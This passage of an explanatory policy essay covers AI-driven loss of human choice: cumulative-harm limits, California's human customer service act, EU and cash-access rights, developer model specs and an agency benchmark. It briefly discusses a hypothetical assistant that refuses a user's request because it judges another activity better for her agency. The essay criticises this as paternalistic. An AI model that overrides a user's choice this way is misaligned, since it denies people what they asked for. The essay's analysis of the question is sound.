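| Refuse the one that adds most mistakes (clinics) | €3.0 million | 1,000 |
| Refuse the least useful (customer service) | €0.6 million | 1,300 |
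| Guarantee an appointment to anyone who needs a doctor's letter | €0.1 million | 1,400 |

Refusing the latest system is simplest, because nobody depends on it yet. But this rewards whoever automated first, and here it would cost the city €2 million a year to protect chatbots that save much less. Refusing the clinics' system would prevent the most mistakes, including the 200 caused by missing letters, but would also end the night-time advice and give up the largest saving.

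Refusing the least useful system seems best, though usefulness is hard to compare when one system saves money and another spares people pain. The council also has no power to ban the chatbots, which belong to private companies. American states have a similar problem when they set a "total maximum daily load", the most of a pollutant that a river can take while still meeting its water standards. They divide the total among the sources, but federal permits cover factories and sewage works while leaving out most farm run-off, so much of the burden can fall on the sources that regulators control. In the city, the burden would tend to fall on the benefits office.

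The cheapest response here is to guarantee appointments, and the city would have found it only through a joint assessment. Assessors should therefore look for ways to repair the connections between systems before they consider refusing any system. Repair won't always be enough. If the limit were 1,200, for example, the city would also have to refuse a system or pay staff to correct mistakes in several systems.

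The council could instead require every service to reduce its mistakes by the same percentage, but this would demand as much from the employers, whose software made things better, as from the suppliers, whose chatbots quadrupled the number of mistakes. The council could also let services buy and sell permits for uncorrected mistakes, as American power stations have traded permits for sulphur dioxide since the 1990s. Trading would reduce mistakes where this is cheapest. But a rich company could buy permits and go on ignoring its customers, and the mistakes could still affect the same 150 people.

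The council could make all approvals for systems under its control expire on the same date, say every four years, to avoid favouring whatever already exists. Old systems, new systems and the human procedures they might replace would then compete on equal terms. Firms would also have less reason to rush their software in before the limit was reached. But suppliers may charge more for a contract they could lose in four years, and staff would have to relearn their work if a system was removed. The council could allow small trials of promising new systems between reviews, so that they didn't have to wait for the next date.

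If the study costs €200,000, a 3% levy on one year's savings would pay for it. This seems fairer than charging only the latest applicant, since all the systems contribute to the total. It would also spare a small charity with a useful app from having to fund research into its larger rivals. The council would need national legislation or voluntary agreements to collect both the levy and the data from private companies.

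Those who pay should not choose the assessors. Kranz and Perls report that the White House council has urged agencies to rely more on environmental documents prepared by the projects' own sponsors, which saves public money but gives an interested party control over the evidence. The city council is also an interested party, because it wants the €2 million from its benefits office, so the city's assessors could work for an independent public auditor.

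A fixed budget and a deadline would help to answer the complaint about cost and delay. The assessors could cover only systems that make serious decisions about at least 1,000 residents a year, and publish their findings within twelve months. They would miss some effects, especially those of small systems that reinforce one another, but this is a reasonable place to start, provided they follow the same residents across all the systems and ask which other services failed those residents that year.

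## General guarantees of human choice

A legislature can set the same minimum for many services at once, such as the right to reach a person or to pay in cash. AI developers can do something similar by training a widely used model to leave certain decisions to people, whatever they use it for. Neither has to prove that a cumulative harm exists or work out how much of it each party caused. The city's assessors, by contrast, had to count the mistakes in four services before they could say that too many went uncorrected.

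### California's right to human customer service

California's governor signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide, whether or not they use chatbots.

Some of the duties are unconditional. A company may not pass off a customer service chatbot as human. During business hours, it must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every customer service channel.

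The time limits are weaker, because a company only has to make a "good faith effort" to meet them. It must try either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. Once she is connected, it must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The effort counts as good faith if the company uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so a 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, pointed out in May that it was unclear how the attorney general would measure or audit a good-faith effort.

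Only public prosecutors, not customers, can sue under the act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text does not specify whether each badly handled call is a separate violation. If it is, 1,000 such calls could cost a company nearly $10 million. If a year of understaffing counts as one violation, the maximum fine is 0.001% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

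If Teresa lived in California, the act would probably cover her energy supplier, her lender and the shop behind her shopping app, provided they were large enough, and perhaps her evening companion. It would not cover the other six areas of her life. The act exempts free services, credit bureaus and hospitals' dealings with patients, and it does not apply to public offices or employers' dealings with job applicants. She would therefore have no new right to deal with a person in job applications, benefits or medical triage, where a mistake could hurt her most.

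The act also does not specify what the person on the line must be able to do. Any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service qualifies, so her lender would comply even if its agent could only read out the refusal.

The act also has a loophole for telephone lines. A company that has no telephone service on 1 January 2027 does not have to start one, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way. The June version of the bill set that date at 1 January 2026, which had already passed. By making the date a year later, legislators gave companies three months after the signing to close their lines and still qualify.

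### What the right costs

Industry groups opposed the bill mainly because of its cost. In June, CalChamber (2026) and 18 other associations warned that rigid time limits could force companies to staff for peak demand at all hours, rush their agents and pass the costs on to consumers. InternetWorks, an association of internet companies, predicted higher prices or fewer services, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). InternetWorks also feared that companies would avoid the duty by replacing helpful chatbots with static help pages.

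Some of these objections apply better to earlier drafts. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised a March version that allowed only five minutes to reach a person. The final act allows fifteen, and the appointment option lets a company spread a busy morning's calls over the rest of the day and the next. The duty also no longer depends on having a chatbot, so companies can't escape it by switching to help pages.

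CalChamber's letter gives no estimate of the cost, but an invented example suggests its rough size. Suppose a company has two million customers and $500 million in revenue. If one customer in ten asks for a person each year, and each conversation costs $10 in staff time, the total is $2 million, which is $1 per customer or 0.4% of revenue. The extra cost would be lower if the company already employed some of the staff. A company with more complicated products or less profitable customers might find it much harder to pay.

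The committee's analysis cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. This resembles a control premium measured in minutes, although people may simply have expected the person to be more helpful. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. If people behave as they say, many will hang up before a 15-minute limit expires.

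Almost all the supporters the committee lists are labour unions, led by the Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-centre staff. Their interest in preserving jobs doesn't count against the rule, because a right to human help requires someone to employ people to provide it. The rule may also protect some of the discretion that replaced workers used to have, if companies let their remaining agents exercise it.

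### The European right to human help

The European right comes from the European Parliament and Council's directive *amending Directive 2011/83/EU as regards financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023). It covers banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments that consumers arrange at a distance, such as online, and it does not guarantee a telephone call. This is narrower than some news reports suggested. In July 2026, Wilson told Irish readers in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that shoppers would soon have a right to speak to someone by telephone.

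If a company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, a customer can insist on human help before she signs a contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases". According to the directive's introductory notes, the help before signing should be free and available during business hours, and justified cases might include major difficulties and contract renewals. The right is meant to help her understand the contract, so it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider a refusal.

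Other EU laws, such as those on mortgages, investments and insurance, take precedence where they have their own rules on explaining a product. Consumer credit also has a separate directive, which goes further and applies from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a borrower can repay, the borrower can ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision. For Teresa's loan, this right is more useful than a conversation before signing. It also supplements the GDPR's right to contest decisions made solely by software.

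Directives depend on national legislation. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) gives 19 June 2026 as the date from which countries had to apply the right to human help, but Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published its law on that day. The directive also requires companies that sell online, not only financial firms, to provide an easy-to-find function for withdrawing from any contract that the law lets customers cancel, normally within 14 days. This protects customers' ability to withdraw during that period without requiring a regulator to judge the products.

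### Cash and offline access

A right to pay in cash protects people in many areas at once, because they can buy food, clothes or a haircut without a bank account, a smartphone or a company's approval. Massachusetts has required shops to accept cash since 1978. New York City has done so since 2020 and also forbids shops to charge cash customers more. A shop there may instead install a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card without a fee, so people who have only cash can still buy things, but they have to use a card.

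Norway strengthened its right to pay in cash in October 2024 but exempted vending machines and unstaffed premises. The rule would therefore not help a driver without a smartphone in an app-only car park, and a shop could avoid it by removing its staff. In Britain, the largest banks have had to assess local access to cash and fill significant gaps since September 2024. Shops may still refuse cash, however, so a pensioner who can easily withdraw £50 may find few places to spend it.

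Campaigners have also sought guarantees of offline service. In 2022 Carlos San Juan, a retired Spanish doctor, collected more than 600,000 signatures under the slogan "I'm old, not an idiot", and Spain's banks promised longer counter hours. The German group Digitalcourage wants a constitutional right not to be forced to use digital services. A 2024 Brussels ordinance moved public services online but required offices to keep offline alternatives, including a counter, a telephone line and post.

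These rules address Illich's radical monopoly directly, because they stop organisations from dropping cash or closing counters one after another. They also solve part of the Ithaca railway problem, because the service no longer depends on how often people use it. But somebody still has to pay for the service. If only one customer in 500 uses cash, the other 499 may reasonably ask how long they should keep paying for tills, safes and deliveries.

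### How serving people's wishes can narrow their choices

A right to reach a person does little for someone who is happy to stay with the software. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) address this situation in *Intent-Aligned AI Systems Deplete Human Agency*. They argue that an *intent-aligned* system, which tries to do what its user intends, will tend to reduce the user's agency over repeated interactions unless its designers make preserving agency a separate goal.

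People's intentions depend partly on what they have recently seen, heard and done, so a system that serves those intentions also changes them. People have few natural defences against this, because the new intentions feel like their own. If the system's objective does not penalise lost agency, an action that pleases the user today scores no lower for leaving her with fewer options next year. Like Quinn's self-torturer, she approves every step. The three researchers illustrate the argument with simulations in which simple learning programs recommend actions.

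Suppose watching videos gives Teresa 11 points of enjoyment an evening and each of four other pastimes gives her 10. Her assistant always recommends the most enjoyable one, so she watches videos every evening. If an unused pastime loses 10% of its appeal each month, because she gets out of practice or loses touch with the people involved, the other four are worth less than 5 points each after seven months. Videos then seem an even better choice than they did at the start. An assistant that recommended the other pastimes on some evenings, at a loss of one point each time, could have kept all five appealing.

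The result depends on the assumption that unused options fade. If Teresa gets bored with videos, or misses the choir more each week she stays away, her intentions will shift back toward the choir and an obedient assistant will send her there. Both happen in real life. The argument is a good reason to test whether systems narrow people's choices, but it does not show that every helpful system does.

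Mitelut and colleagues also propose that AI systems, rather than people, should increasingly evaluate how an interaction will affect someone's future agency, since people may be unable to judge this for themselves. This is the most contestable part of their argument, because an assistant that refused to recommend videos to Teresa after calculating that singing was better for her agency would be overriding her choice.

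### What AI developers promise

OpenAI made human agency one of five values in the October 2026 update to its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should understand people's intentions and values when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

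The new text nearly answers the objection about paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which the model should neither follow instructions only literally nor privately decide what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. For Teresa's evenings, this would mean that the model mentions the choir and then plays the video if she still wants it.

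OpenAI had defended a similar restraint in March in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if it trained its models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. This is a strong reason not to let a single company decide how people should live, but it leaves the problem of narrowing choices partly unsolved, because a model that always defers after one reminder will still go along with many choices that each look reasonable.

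Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses the same problem by treating reliance on Claude as acceptable when users would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should provide it, but if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should help her do that instead. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

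The constitution also applies something like joint assessment to a single system. Anthropic notes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, because such attempts used to need the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and employees, who could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this same check on power.

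Companies that build products on Claude may not remove some of Anthropic's protections for users. They may restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against the people using it. Whatever the company's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The new guidance on supporting agency in OpenAI's document consists of defaults, which can be overridden. This suits people who want quick answers, but it gives less protection to a pupil who wants to avoid doing his homework.

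One design choice of this kind can take effect in tutoring, letter writing, shopping and evening conversation at once, without four regulators having to agree on it. The Turkish school experiment gives some reason to think such choices matter, since pupils whose tutor gave hints avoided the loss that the ordinary chatbot caused. But if a developer's idea of healthy independence is wrong, people will meet the same mistake in all of these areas, which is a form of algorithmic monoculture.

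Developers can also rewrite their promises. Mowshowitz notes that the October update moved a rule about controlling side effects from a level that nobody outside OpenAI can override to one that users can override. Commercial pressure may also lead developers to weaken their promises, since Claude's users approved more than average of conversations that put their agency at risk. A model in a recruiter's software takes instructions from the recruiter, and the applicant cannot tell it what she intends, so a promise to respect users' intentions does little for her.

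### Testing whether models support agency

A written promise does not show how a model behaves. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests language models for six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write and check the simulated users' questions, and a language model scores the answers.

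Assistants gave low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models and models better trained to follow instructions did not consistently support agency more, which fits the view of Mitelut and colleagues that agency has to be a separate goal. The benchmark dates from September 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it tested, so its ranking does not apply to the assistants people use today.

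The mixed result for Anthropic also shows a problem with averages. Suppose one assistant scores 60 on all six behaviours and another scores 80 on five and 10 on the sixth. The second has the higher average, about 68, but if the sixth behaviour is avoiding manipulation, many people would sensibly prefer the first. Someone who takes the floor view would set a minimum for each behaviour, so that a high score for encouraging learning could not make up for a low score for avoiding manipulation.

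*HumanAgencyBench* scores a model's replies but doesn't measure their later effects on users. An assistant may encourage learning in every answer and still have users who skip that part. It may also lose points for giving a direct answer to someone who had good reason to want one. To test the prediction about repeated interactions, researchers would have to follow real users for months and record how many different things they still choose to do.

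### When people can reach a person but not change the decision

A general guarantee is much easier to enforce than a limit on total harm. A prosecutor who suspects a Californian company could have staff call it 200 times and record how long they wait, without needing to know what other software its customers deal with. A guarantee also avoids the unfairness of refusing whichever system comes last, because a company's duty does not depend on how much others have already automated.

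The effect of a guarantee depends on how many people use it and what the person they reach can do. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 claims. If a share *u* of the claimants reach a person, and that person corrects a share *p* of the refusals they review, then 100(1 − *up*) wrongful refusals remain.

| Claimants who reach a person | Mistakes that person corrects | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50 |
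| 40% | 50% | 80 |
| 40% | 100% | 60 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

In the last row, everyone reaches a person, but that person changes nothing. California's act affects only the first column, access to a person, so a company could meet every time limit without a single outcome being changed. Human review of credit decisions in the EU can raise the second column, how often the person changes the outcome, but only if borrowers know about it and reviewers disagree with the software when they should.

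People may fail to use a guarantee because they don't know about it, don't have time or assume that it won't help. A company could then repeat the railway's mistake in Ithaca and cite the low number of requests as proof that nobody wants human service. Price can also deter people, because the Californian act does not forbid companies from charging for speaking to an agent. Teresa would be among the first to give up the right if they did.

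A person at one company also can't fix a problem that several organisations cause together. In the city example, the benefits office wrongly refused 200 claims because the clinics' software had kept sick claimants from getting a doctor's letter. Unlike a call-centre agent, an official with full power to overturn refusals could have corrected them one by one, but neither could have given the next claimant a doctor's appointment.

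Legislators could make the guarantee more useful by requiring organisations to publish how many people ask for a human agent, how long they wait and how often the agent changes the outcome. The last figure would help to identify agents who have no power, provided an auditor also checked a small sample of refusals for mistakes. Organisations already log most of this information, so publishing it would be a cheap way to decide where a full joint assessment is worth its cost.
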